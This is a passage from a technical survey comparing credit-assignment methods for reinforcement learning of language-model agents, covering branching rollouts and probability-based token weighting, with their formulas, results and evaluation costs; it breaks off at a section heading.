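Segment policy optimisation (SPO) reduces the number of value estimates by making them only at the boundaries between longer segments. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) adapted both versions of SPO to agents that do household tasks in a text simulator, shop on a simulated website or answer questions by searching.

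Their version of SPO-chain splits a successful rollout into three parts and grades eight continuations from each of the two internal boundaries, for 16 extra evaluations. SPO-tree generates the whole group as a tree, in which the policy writes two openings, continues each in two ways, and finishes each of those in two ways. The value of a branching point is the average score of the endings below it, so the eight endings need only eight evaluations, as in an ordinary group. But each internal value is based on only two or four scores. Averaged over the three tasks, SPO-tree succeeded 42.4% of the time with a 2-billion-parameter model, far below GRPO's 54.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the two were about equal, at 60.4% for SPO-tree and 60.1% for GRPO.

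Jung and colleagues' own method, PROVER, uses its extra evaluations on one segment per group. It applies only to groups in which one to three of the eight rollouts succeed. A language model compares the shortest success with the failures and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may explain the difference. The policy then writes eight continuations from the point before the segment and eight from the point after it. Only the graded outcomes of these continuations determine the bonus added to the GRPO advantage of the segment's tokens. For example, if two of the first eight and six of the second eight succeed, the bonus is 0.5.

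An eligible group needs 24 evaluations instead of 8. Many groups are not eligible, so evaluations over a whole run rose by only about 9% to 40%, depending on the model and task. For the 4-billion-parameter model on the shopping task, evaluations rose by about 33% but generated tokens rose by only 12%, because branches are short.

Jung and colleagues also ran GRPO with enough extra rollouts to match PROVER's total. Each rollout gets one score, so this control also matches PROVER's number of evaluations.

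| Average success over three tasks | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many rollouts as PROVER | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

GRPO did not improve on average when it used the extra evaluations for more whole attempts. The segments also had to be chosen well, since with randomly chosen segments the larger model averaged 59.7%, no better than GRPO. Using a language model to choose the segments cost between 4 and 11 cents per training step, which is small relative to the gain. However, the reported variation comes from repeated tests of the trained models, so it does not show how much the results would differ between training runs.

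The difference between the two success rates is an unbiased estimate for a segment once it has been chosen, but PROVER discards negative estimates. If the true success rate is 25% both before and after a segment, the estimate will still be positive by chance about 39% of the time, and this useless segment will receive an average bonus of about 0.08.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses branches as training data. In its method, SRPO, the policy identifies the first wrong step in its own failed solution. It then writes a group of new endings from just before that step, and the trainer updates the policy only on the tokens of those endings. The trainer also grades an ordinary group of the same size, so with groups of eight, a prompt needs at least 16 evaluations.

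Samanta and colleagues analyse an idealised version that always detects states where a better action exists. If the policy reaches such states with probability $p$, targeted branching needs $1/p^2$ times fewer samples than random branching, and the guaranteed improvement per update is $1/p$ times larger. At $p = 0.1$, this is 100 times fewer samples and ten times the guaranteed improvement.

Real policies often misidentify the faulty step, so these figures are an upper limit on what to expect. New endings succeeded nearly twice as often when the retained text was free of errors. On programming problems, SRPO learned two to three times faster than GRPO or random branching. If that speed-up is measured in updates and GRPO grades only one group per prompt, learning twice as fast would only offset SRPO's doubled evaluations.

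### Counterfactual Rollout Replay

Li and colleagues' method compares the action the policy took with one alternative. It trains a 14-billion-parameter coding agent in four stages.

1. **Choose the steps.** After a rollout is complete, the trainer gives each step a priority of $H_t(1 + 0.6\,c_t)$. $H_t$ is the policy's entropy at that step, a measure of how evenly it spread its probability over the possible next tokens. The number $c_t$ is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for running a focused test, 0.75 for a shell command and 1 for an edit. An edit with an entropy of 0.7 therefore has a priority of 1.12, ahead of a file read with an entropy of 1.0. The trainer takes the top four steps and skips any with an entropy of 0.4 or less.
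2. **Restore the sandbox.** The repository and the agent's history return to their state just before the chosen step.
3. **Try something else.** The policy picks a different action and then works as usual until the attempt ends.
4. **Grade the new patch.** The same hidden tests score it 1 or 0.

The advantage of the original action is then

$$A_t = R(\text{original}) - R(\text{alternative}).$$

At a re-run step, the advantage can be +1, 0 or −1. At all other steps, it is the rollout's score minus the group average. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the agent makes a nearly correct edit but misspells an error message, and the patch fails. A slightly different edit from the same point leads to a patch that passes, so the original edit gets −1. In another example, the agent opens a test file that contains the number it needs to change. When it opens the documentation instead, the attempt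 fails, so opening the test file gets +1.

Most comparisons end in a tie. Judging from Li and colleagues' log of 20,000 branches, about 77% of those that started with a valid action got the same score as the original. A tie still changes the update, because the resulting 0 replaces the group advantage, so the policy no longer gets credit or blame for a step that seems to have made no difference.

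Trainers could also use the same branches to find better training examples. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing a rollout with its best branch whenever the branch scored higher. They ran each method three times, with 48 GPU-hours per run. Models trained this way solved 34.4% of the test problems, compared with 36.2% when they used the branches to compute advantages and 33.3% with ordinary GRPO.

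### What the comparison estimates

Li and colleagues prove that, for a step fixed in advance and a sandbox that behaves the same way every time, the expected value of $A_t$ is

$$Q(s_t, a_t) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \neq a_t}\big[Q(s_t, \tilde a)\big],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average final score after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This is not the usual advantage, because the baseline leaves out the chosen action. If the alternatives follow the policy's own probabilities and the chosen action has probability $p$, the definitions imply that the comparison equals the usual advantage divided by $1-p$.

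Suppose the policy picks an action 80% of the time and succeeds 60% of the time after taking it, but only 20% of the time after taking an alternative. Its overall success rate is 52%, so the action's usual advantage is 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08. Comparing the action with the alternatives gives 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, five times as much. The method therefore exaggerates the importance of actions the policy already favours, although the entropy threshold excludes the most extreme cases.

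The method departs further by choosing the steps after seeing the whole rollout, which gives special weight to uncertain steps and edits. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the full method optimises a weighted objective and has no proof of convergence. Because the policy might have succeeded or failed by luck after either choice, a single pair of endings is also weak evidence about any one action, and the case for the method therefore rests on its measured results.

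### Equal time, unequal evaluations

Counterfactual Rollout Replay uses eight rollouts per prompt and up to four branches from each, so it needs up to 40 evaluations per prompt where GRPO needs 8. A full run of 24,000 rollouts needs up to 120,000 evaluations. The run took 321 H100-hours, 71% more than the 188 GRPO took with the same number of original rollouts. The increase was this small because the new endings were short, averaging at least 440 tokens against about 3,200 for a full rollout, and because the tests ran quickly. For each batch of 64 rollouts, branching added 36 seconds for creating and restoring sandboxes, 28 for generation and 6 for tests.

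Li and colleagues then ran GRPO for as long as their method on the same eight GPUs. They tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The table also includes the number of evaluations, assuming the maximum of four branches per rollout.

| Hours | GRPO: evaluations | GRPO: issues solved | With branches: evaluations | With branches: issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,648 | 34.6% | up to 43,520 | 37.2% |
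| 20 | 20,992 | 36.1% | up to 72,320 | 40.1% |
| 30 | 29,632 | 36.5% | up to 97,280 | 40.9% |
| 40 | 37,824 | 36.7% | up to 120,000 | 41.7% |

At equal time, branching leads GRPO by 5 percentage points. At a similar number of evaluations, it leads by only 0.5 points, with 37.2% after at most 43,520 evaluations compared with GRPO's 36.7% after 37,824. But GRPO had nearly stopped improving by then, gaining only 0.2 points from its last 8,192 rollouts. Branching seems to raise the level at which training flattens out, but to do little to increase the gain from each early evaluation. Nobody has tested whether GRPO would stay at this level with 120,000 evaluations.

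A higher price per evaluation would weaken the case for branches. In the full runs, an original rollout used about 48 GPU-seconds with its branches and 28 without. If each evaluation cost as much as another GPU-minute, the totals would be equivalent to about 348 and 88 GPU-seconds, and the ratio would rise from 1.7 to 3.9. For the price of the first 8,704 rollouts with branches, a developer could run about 34,000 ordinary ones. Going by the table, the lead at that budget would be only about half a point.

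Li and colleagues tested a related change by multiplying the compute needed to create, restore and run the branches, while keeping each run at 48 GPU-hours. Branching solved 36.2% of the issues with the normal amount of compute for these steps, 34.8% with twice as much, and 33.2% with four times as much, just below GRPO's 33.4%. The break-even point is approximate because each setting was run only once.

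Using fewer branches would avoid many of the evaluations. One branch per rollout improved on GRPO by 2.2 points, four by 5.3 and sixteen by 5.6. In a group of eight rollouts, each additional branch per rollout adds 8 evaluations, so going from one branch to four takes 24 more evaluations for another 3.1 points, and going from four to sixteen takes 96 more for only 0.3 points. With four branches per rollout, testing four different steps once each also worked better than testing one step four times, although this comparison again used single runs.

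### Predicting most steps and checking a few

Meng and colleagues reduce the number of branches by re-running only a random sample of actions. Their method, PCCC-RL (for prefix-conditioned counterfactual credit), trains an agent to search for passages, read them, verify claims and give an answer with supporting evidence. The final score is 1 only if the answer is correct and the evidence is complete.

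For each action, a small network trained on earlier batches predicts a credit $d$ between −1 and 1. The trainer then checks the action with a known probability $q$. To do so, it restores the saved state twice, runs the original action once and an alternative once, and has the same policy finish both. The difference between the two final scores is $D$. The action's credit is

$$\hat\Delta = \begin{cases} d + \dfrac{D-d}{q} & \text{if the trainer checks it,} \\ d & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

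Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the measured difference would be 1, and the trainer checks the action with probability $q = 0.25$. If the trainer checks it, the credit is 0.2 + (1 − 0.2)/0.25 = 3.4. If not, the credit stays at 0.2. The average is 0.25 × 3.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 1.0, which is the correct value. Dividing by $q$ gives the checked actions extra weight to account for similar ones that the trainer did not check. The correction works only if the network makes its predictions before seeing the new results and the trainer divides by the probability it actually used.

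The price of this correction is noise. Writing $\Delta$ for the true credit and $\sigma_D^2$ for the variance of the measured difference, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_D^2}{q} + \left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)(d - \Delta)^2.$$

If the difference in the example is always 1, the first term is 0 and the second is 3 × 0.64 = 1.92. Improving the prediction to 0.8 would reduce the second term to 0.12. No prediction can reduce the first term, because it comes from randomness in the two endings. When $\sigma_D^2$ is 0.5, for instance, checking a quarter of the actions gives a first term of 2.

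### Where to spend the checks

Meng and colleagues choose the probabilities so as to minimise the noise in the update within a fixed budget. Each action $i$ has an expected cost $c_i$ and a weight $w_i$, which is the squared size of its effect on the policy's parameters times the expected squared error of its prediction. Minimising $\sum_i w_i/q_i$ while keeping $\sum_i c_i q_i$ within the budget gives

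$$q_i = \sqrt{\frac{w_i}{\eta\, c_i}},$$

limited to the range from a minimum probability to 1. The trainer adjusts $\eta$ until the expected cost fits the budget. An action with four times the weight is twice as likely to get a check, and one that costs four times as much is half as likely. Meng and colleagues measure cost in generated tokens. With an expensive grader, $c_i$ should also include the price of two evaluations, which would make long and short endings more equal in cost.

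The minimum probability in the main runs was 5%, so one update could multiply a prediction error by up to 20. The largest 1% of contributions made up 26% of the total. In a stress test, 4 of 32 restarts became unstable. Raising the minimum to 20% and doubling the budget eliminated these failures but did not improve the trained agent's accuracy.

Meng and colleagues choose the alternative without looking at the original action, so the baseline cannot depend on that action. In their example, one action scores 0 and another scores 1. If the baseline always equals the chosen action's score, subtracting it always gives 0, and the policy learns nothing even though one action is better. In training, a baseline that depended on the action lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several passages. The baseline in Counterfactual Rollout Replay depends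 mildly on the original action, because the method excludes that action from the alternatives.

### Does the same number of tokens mean the same number of evaluations?

Meng and colleagues gave every method 100 million generated tokens, including those in the re-run endings. They compared PCCC-RL with two baselines. The first used all its tokens on fresh rollouts. The second had the same access to re-run steps as PCCC-RL but used a network's fitted scores as advantages, without the correction. The table shows how often the trained agents gave a correct answer with complete evidence, averaged over eight runs. HotpotQA is another set of questions that require several passages.

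| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| PCCC-RL | 56.71% | 36.82% |
| Gain over fresh rollouts only | 4.88 points | 5.80 points |
| Gain over equal access to re-run steps | 4.19 points | 3.86 points |

PCCC-RL used more evaluations than the fresh-rollout baseline. Meng and colleagues give no evaluation count, but their other figures allow an estimate. On MuSiQue, the agent took 6.6 actions per attempt and the trainer checked each with an average probability of about 0.137, which gives 0.9 checks and 1.8 extra evaluations per attempt. Each attempt therefore needed about 2.8 evaluations, compared with more than 14 if the trainer had checked every action. Re-run endings used nearly half of the tokens, so PCCC-RL made only about 53% as many original attempts as the baseline. In total, it used about 1.5 times as many evaluations as the baseline on MuSiQue and 1.4 times as many on HotpotQA.

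The additional evaluations probably do not explain the gain. The fresh-rollout baseline used almost twice the computation, and so roughly twice the evaluations, but reached only 32.5% on MuSiQue and 52.6% on HotpotQA. The method with equal access to re-run steps followed the same checking schedule, so it should have used about as many evaluations as PCCC-RL, yet it finished about 4 points behind.

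The evidence for the rule that allocates the checks is weaker. At 100 million tokens, the rule beat uniform checking by about 1 point on MuSiQue. At the largest computing budget Meng and colleagues compared, uniform checking reached 39.5% and PCCC-RL 36.8%, although results varied by more than 3 points between runs. The correction showed no clear advantage after a single update from the same saved policy, so its benefit appears only over many updates.

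### The evaluation count for branch rollouts

The following counts are for a group of eight rollouts and include their original scores. They cover only requests for a score, so they exclude calls to the language model that selects PROVER's segments.

| Method | Where it branches | Evaluations per group |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | nowhere | 8 |
| SPO-tree, as adapted by Jung and colleagues | at fixed points in a tree | 8 |
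| SRPO | before the first wrong step of a failure | at least 16 |
| PCCC-RL, on MuSiQue | at a random sample of actions | about 22 |
| PROVER | before and after one segment | 24 if eligible, otherwise 8 |
| SPO-chain, as adapted by Jung and colleagues | at two points in each success | 24 to 56 if eligible, otherwise 8 |
| Counterfactual Rollout Replay | at up to four steps per rollout | up to 40 |
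| VinePPO, with ten steps per solution | at every step | up to 728 |

These methods solve different tasks, so a lower count does not make one better than another. The higher a method's count, the more a change in the price of grading would affect its total cost.

### When branching is practical

To re-run a step, the trainer must restore the state that preceded it. For a mathematics solution, the trainer only has to give the model the earlier text again. For a coding agent, it must also restore the files, and for a search agent, the state of the tools. Meng and colleagues checked nearly 40,000 restorations of a local search service and found no differences in the fields they compared. Live websites are harder to restore, and some actions, such as sending an email or placing an order, can't be reversed. The trainer can explore alternatives to those actions only in an isolated copy of the environment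 or a simulator.

The tools must also behave consistently. Before training, Li and colleagues ran the reference solution of each of roughly 3,800 candidate tasks three times, about 11,300 test runs in total, and discarded the 7% to 9% of tasks whose results varied. They also froze software package versions and replayed recorded network responses. When they randomised 10% of the replayed tool outputs, the share of issues solved fell from 36.2% to 34.8%, still above GRPO's 33.4%.

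Consistent faults are more dangerous than random ones because averaging does not remove them. If restoring a sandbox always shuts down a server that the tests need, every alternative will fail. Counterfactual Rollout Replay would then give the original action undeserved credit, because it keeps that action's score from the undisturbed run. PCCC-RL re-runs both actions, which takes a second evaluation but protects against this error because the fault would affect both.

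The grader has to be accurate as well as affordable. One wrong score changes $D$ by 1, and PCCC-RL multiplies that error by $1/q$, which is 4 when it checks a quarter of the actions. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the training scores, PCCC-RL's accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 36.8% to 30.2%, and its lead over the method with equal access to re-run steps almost disappeared.

When a fast, reliable test suite does the grading, the extra evaluations can be a small part of the total cost, as they were for Li and colleagues. Grading the 96,000 branches of their full run with a language model at 1.3 cents per call would add about $1,250. At $1 to $10 per human rating, the same branches would cost $96,000 to $960,000, so a developer who relies on human ratings has good reason to look first for credit-assignment methods that need no new grading.

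## How much can the policy work out without another evaluation?

A pass/fail score carries at most one bit of information, so it cannot by itself divide the credit among hundreds of tokens. Branching supplies the missing detail with new scores. A cheaper family of methods takes it from what the policy already knows about the task. The trainer keeps the rollout's original advantage $A$ and, in the simplest form, multiplies it by a weight for each token:

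$$A_t = w_t\,A$$

To get the weights, the trainer usually reruns the policy on a finished response with a different prompt and compares the token probabilities. Each rerun takes one forward pass, which computes probabilities without generating text or changing parameters. This is much faster than generation because the policy processes the tokens of an existing text in parallel but generates new ones one at a time. None of this uses the grader, so each rollout still needs only one evaluation.

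Non-negative weights can change the size of the credit but not flip its sign. Fibonacci program C has an advantage of −0.25 under all-or-nothing scoring. With a weight of 0.2 on its correct opening lines and 2 on its faulty loop, the opening lines get −0.05 and the loop gets −0.5. Training still makes the correct lines less likely, though by less than before. When every response in a group gets the same reward, GRPO's advantages are all zero, and they stay zero under any weighting.

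### Reading a response with and without the grading criteria

*CoRT* presents a method for tasks that come with a rubric. It works in five steps.

1. The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt that contains the grading criteria.
2. The grader scores each response, and GRPO turns the scores into one advantage per response.
3. The policy reads each response again after a matching prompt without the criteria. For each token $y_t$, the trainer computes how much the criteria $c$ changed its log-probability: $\log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$.
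4. The trainer converts these differences into weights, keeps them within fixed bounds and normalises them over the response.
5. It multiplies the response's advantage by each token's weight and updates the policy.

Suppose a criterion asks for exactly three bullet points. Adding this criterion to the prompt makes the bullet symbols much more likely but hardly changes the probability of a word like "the". If the response has an advantage of 0.5, a weight of 1.6 would give each bullet symbol an advantage of 0.8, and a weight of 0.8 would give "the" an advantage of 0.4.

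The method adds one forward pass per response. It beat GRPO with the same reward by an average of 4.4 percentage points on instruction-following benchmarks, across several instruction-tuned models and both coarse and fine-grained rewards. It did better in the vast majority of individual comparisons and was competitive with methods that train a separate model to find the relevant tokens. The method needs criteria that can be removed from the prompt, which a mathematics problem with a simple answer check does not have.

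A rubric grader often returns a verdict on each criterion, and CoRT uses only their total. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, keep the verdicts separate. If criterion $j$ is worth $s_j$ points out of a possible $S$, $z_{ij}$ is 1 when response $i$ meets it and 0 otherwise, and $\bar z_j$ is the group's average, the credit for that criterion is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{s_j}{S}\,(z_{ij} - \bar z_j).$$

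Suppose two criteria are worth the same number of points, and half the responses in the group meet each one. A response that meets the first and fails the second gets credits of +0.25 and −0.25. Ordinary training adds these to zero, so the response contributes nothing to the update. CoCA instead runs the policy on the response with one criterion at a time in the prompt, and gives more of each credit to the tokens where that criterion changes the policy's predictions most.

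CoCA needs one extra forward pass for each criterion it treats this way, up to a fixed limit per response, and no extra grading. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it improved on standard rubric-based training by 4.2% on average over seven medical and scientific benchmarks. Part of this gain comes from using the verdicts on individual criteria, which the grader had already produced and which ordinary training throws away.

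If no rubric exists, the policy can write one, but this requires generating more text. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) has the policy write four candidate sets of criteria, each up to 4,096 tokens long, from a task's rollouts. It then selects one set, rereads the responses with those criteria and adds a correction to the token advantages. The procedure also calls an outside model, Qwen3.5-plus, for verification, so it takes considerably more compute than a second reading.

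### Telling the policy how the attempt ended

Hindsight can replace the rubric. In the single-rollout method that Chen and colleagues compared with GRPO, the policy evaluates each position twice: once with the text that preceded it, and once with the rest of the rollout and the grader's verdict added. The second context leaves out the token at that position. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the two distributions over possible next tokens, $R$ is the score and $b$ is the average of earlier scores, the token's advantage is

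$$A_t = (R - b)\,\frac{\text{JSD}(p_t, q_t)}{\log 2}.$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Dividing by $\log 2$ keeps the weight between 0 and 1. If there are two possible tokens and hindsight lowers the probability of the first from 90% to 50%, the weight is about 0.15. A success with a baseline of 0.25 then gives that position an advantage of 0.11, compared with 0.75 under uniform credit.

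The method doesn't need to generate new text, but the additional reading takes time. On mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the method took 140 minutes and GRPO took 93, even though GRPO used eight rollouts per prompt. The runs were not perfectly matched in hardware and number of prompts. Chen and colleagues also point out that they did not run a control with every weight set to 1. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the weights helped or the historical baseline accounted for the whole effect.

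Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, apply a similar idea to whole actions. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and computes how likely the policy now finds each action it took. It does not construct the ending that a different action would have produced. With $h_t$ for the action's average token probability in hindsight (a geometric mean, sharpened by a temperature setting), the credit ratio is

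$$\rho_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{h_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_k h_k},\; C_{\min},\; C_{\max}\right).$$

The trainer multiplies this ratio by the final reward, discounted so that earlier steps count for less. It normalises the result over the group and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

In theory, the ratio's denominator should be the action's probability before the policy knew the outcome. HCAPO approximates it with the average hindsight probability over the rollout, which can reward actions for being predictable. Suppose a rollout has three actions, with hindsight probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average is 0.6, so their ratios before clipping are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. But if the policy would also have given the first action a probability of 0.9 without hindsight, its ratio should be 1, because knowing the outcome didn't change the probability.

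With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, HCAPO reached a 91.4% success rate on ALFWorld, a text simulator of household tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, HCAPO reached 73.8%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO. These are large gains for a method that adds no rollouts and no evaluations, but they may not all come from hindsight, because the added term also discounts by time and so favours shorter solutions.

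### Comparing the policy before and after advice

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) turns the outcome into written advice first. After a rollout, a second language model, the reflector, reads what happened from a given state onwards and writes feedback for that state, for example to pick up the green key before moving to the box. The trainer puts the feedback into the policy's prompt and measures how the probability of each possible action changes. This is retrospective in-context learning, or RICL. With $\pi_0$ for the policy without advice and $\pi'_i$ for the policy with the advice from rollout $i$, RICL estimates the advantage by averaging over the rollouts:

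$$\hat A(s,a) = \beta \cdot \text{mean}_i\big[\log \pi'_i(a\mid s) - \log \pi_0(a\mid s) + C_i(s)\big].$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the scale, and $C_i(s)$ shifts every action in a state by the same amount. If the advice raises the probability of picking up the key from 0.2 to 0.6, the difference between the logarithms is 1.10. If it lowers the probability of moving to the box from 0.5 to 0.2, the difference is −0.92.

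The paper proves that, for any two policies, this difference is proportional to the advantage under some reward function, but that function need not be the actual task's reward. The theorem holds even if the advice is useless, so the case for RICL depends on whether the reflector understands the task.

In one test, an agent on a line of cells had to fetch a key at the left end and open a door at the right end. RICL estimated the advantages about as accurately from 10 rollouts as ordinary averaging did from 1,000. This task favours the method, since a language model can work out the solution from the rules alone.

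RICOL, the training method built on RICL, moves the policy part of the way towards its advised version after each batch. On four tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way reached roughly the same success rates as PPO with about a tenth of the environment steps. If episodes are about equally long in both runs, it also needed about a tenth as many final scores. The factor of ten is only a rough guide, because the PPO run used a different base model, from the Qwen family, and RICOL finished with a second training stage that used the real rewards directly.

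RICOL moves much of the work to the reflector, which was GPT-4o mini in the experiments. The reflector writes one piece of feedback for every state in every rollout, so a 50-step episode needs 50 calls. The policy also has to compute the probability of every possible action in each state, which is practical with a few possible moves but not with free-form code edits. Sampling actions could replace the full list, but the experiments did not test this. Training can tolerate some incorrect feedback. In a test with artificial feedback that told the policy to keep or change each action, training still worked when only 70% of the feedback was correct, compared with the 50% expected from random feedback.

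### Hiding part of the reasoning

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, change the response instead of the prompt. They replace one span of the reasoning, such as "23 + 45 = 68", with placeholder tokens and measure how much less likely the final answer becomes. For a prompt $x$, reasoning $r$, answer $a$ and span $s_k$, the importance is

$$I(s_k) = \log P(a \mid x, r) - \log P(a \mid x, r_{-s_k}),$$

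where $r_{-s_k}$ is the reasoning with the span hidden. If the answer's probability drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the importance is 1.39. The trainer rescales the importances within each response, so that the least important span gets a weight of 0.5 and the most important gets 4. Text outside the detected spans gets 1, and the final answer gets 1.5.

Each hidden span takes its own forward pass, with at most 10 spans per response. Training took 32% to 74% longer, depending on the model. For one model, the forward passes for hidden spans took 36 seconds per step, and generation took 42 seconds.

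Khandoga and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to compare the weights with random weights and with inverted weights, which favour the least important spans. They averaged each accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Measured weights | Uniform weights | Random weights | Inverted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3% | 83.4% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
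| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% | 76.4% |

The gains are small, and only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B is statistically significant at the end of training. But the inverted weights did worst with all three models. This is better evidence than a gain over uniform credit alone, because it shows that the direction of the weighting matters.

With the measured weights, the models reached the final accuracy of ordinary training after 100 to 225 of the 500 steps, which would save more than half of the evaluations. This comparison may overstate the saving, because learning curves flatten towards the end and ordinary training could also have been close to its final accuracy long before step 500. Averaged over the whole run, the lead was only 0.5 to 0.7 points.

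On programming problems, the weights did not help. The best checkpoint with uniform weights solved 54.2% of the problems, and the best with measured weights solved 53.7%. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that a program's correctness depends on many parts at once. They also detected spans using rules designed for arithmetic rather than for loops and conditions.

Even in mathematics, the measure can miss a decisive step. In one worked solution, the final subtraction, 36 − 10 + 2 = 28, had the lowest importance, probably because the next line repeats the result, so the policy can still find 28 after the trainer hides the calculation. The measure also tracks influence on the answer the policy gave, whether or not that answer was right. Spans in wrong solutions had slightly higher average importance than spans in correct ones.

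### Counterfactual methods that still need the grader

Some methods with similar names do execute their alternatives. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train a pair of models in which a "Thinker" writes the reasoning and a "Solver" gives the answer. Their method, CCPO, measures the Thinker's contribution as

$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}},$$

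where $R_{\text{solo}}$ is the score when the Solver answers alone. The Solver really writes this second answer and the verifier really scores it. If both answers are correct, the Thinker gets no credit, which discourages it from relying on a capable partner.

With GRPO, CCPO beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Other results were mixed, and one model dropped from 57.5% to 45.0% on a smaller competition set. Li, Tian and colleagues say the comparisons are not matched for compute because CCPO makes extra verifier calls, so the gains may partly come from the additional evaluation.

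*Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents C3, which is also a branching method. The trainer saves the state before one model sends a message to another, samples several alternative messages, and restarts from the saved state with each. A frozen copy of the policy finishes the collaboration, and the evaluator scores every ending. C3 compares each message's score with the average of the others, as in RLOO. If three messages have one ending each, with scores of 1, 0 and 0, they get +1, −0.5 and −0.5, and this takes three evaluations. C3 beat established methods on mathematics and coding with equal evaluation budgets, so it uses evaluations well, though it still needs them to compare messages.

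| Method | Extra reading | Extra generation | New evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRT | 1 pass per response | none | 0 |
| CoCA | 1 pass per selected criterion | none | 0 |
| Hindsight weights (Chen and colleagues) | scoring with and without the future | none | 0 |
| HCAPO | scoring of each action with the outcome | none | 0 |
| Span masking | up to 10 passes per response | none | 0 |
| RICOL | every action in every state | feedback for every state | 0 |
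| CCPO | none | answers by the Solver alone | 1 per such answer |
| C3 | none | alternative messages and endings | 1 per ending |

### Does a change in probability show what caused success?

The methods that avoid new evaluations all assume that a probability shift carries information about which tokens deserve credit. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) tested this assumption on 400 solutions to 100 mathematics questions. The policy read each solution twice, once after a prompt that praised it as correct and brilliant, and once after a prompt that condemned it as wrong and incoherent. If the shifts reflected success and failure, the probabilities of many tokens should have moved in opposite directions under the two prompts.

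Only 8% to 10% of tokens shifted noticeably under both prompts, and 91% to 96% of these moved in the same direction under both. The largest shifts were on words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", while digits and mathematical signs hardly moved. He and colleagues got the same result with three other pairs of prompts, including a pair in which one prompt supplied a correct reference solution and the other an incorrect one. They conclude that the shifts mainly measure how sensitive a token is to changes in the prompt.

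They then built a training method that gives sensitive tokens less credit, and it consistently beat GRPO over the same number of updates. CoCA gives sensitive tokens more credit and also improved on its baseline. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the type of information the tokens are sensitive to. A single criterion, such as naming a drug's side effects, concerns particular words in the response, whereas a verdict on the whole solution does not. This makes the case for rubric-based weights stronger than the case for weights based only on a final verdict. *Beyond Entropy* defends the more general assumption that disagreement between predictions with and without a reference solution reliably indicates whether a token is correct. It reports theoretical and experimental evidence for this, which is hard to reconcile with the reference-solution test by He and colleagues.

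Zhu and colleagues followed the direction of the shifts by training the policy to imitate the predictions it makes when the rubric is in the prompt. The average score on the seven benchmarks fell from 55.3% to 50.4%. Rubric-based reinforcement learning alone reached 60.3%, and adding imitation training lowered this to 56.7%.

Imitation can fail even when the rubric makes the policy better. Suppose the policy gives 50% to a wrong token and 25% to each of two correct ones. With the rubric, it gives 45% to the wrong token, 54.9% to the first correct one and 0.1% to the second, so it is right 55% of the time instead of 50%. But a small step towards these predictions, of the kind Zhu and colleagues analyse, makes the policy worse. The step pushes each token up or down in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the rubric to its probability without it, so it pushes the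 second correct token down far more strongly than it pushes the first up.

### An audit against re-run steps

A more direct test compares credit signals with the results of executing different actions. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) does this in ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. At each step studied, Zhang restored the state, ran the original action and four alternatives, and had the same policy finish each attempt. The step's measured contribution is the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives.

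In the first version of the paper, Zhang reported that none of three common signals found the important steps better than chance: a language model's judgments of each step, probability ratios based on the outcome, and the policy's own confidence. The revised version is more cautious. With three endings per action, a 72-billion-parameter judge's ranking of the steps in a rollout had a median correlation of 0.11 with the measured ranking, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. This is weak but statistically better than chance. For a hindsight score adapted from HCAPO, the correlation was 0.02, with an uncertainty range from −0.11 to 0.08.

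The measured contributions are uncertain. Zhang repeated the measurement for 172 steps from 43 rollouts, with 16 endings per action in each of two independent sets, for a total of 27,520 endings. Between the two sets, the sizes of the contributions had a correlation of 0.74, but their rank order had a correlation of only 0.33. Zhang could distinguish the contribution from zero at only 3 of the 172 steps. A credit signal could therefore match the true contributions better than it matches these measurements. With 16 endings, the hindsight score's correlation rose to 0.20, but the range of −0.32 to 0.60 is too wide to show whether the score tracks the contributions.

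The audit covers one policy in one environment, and its hindsight score is not identical to the original. Its results give good reason to doubt that these signals identify the steps that caused success, but the signals may still contain useful information.

### Weights can help without finding the cause

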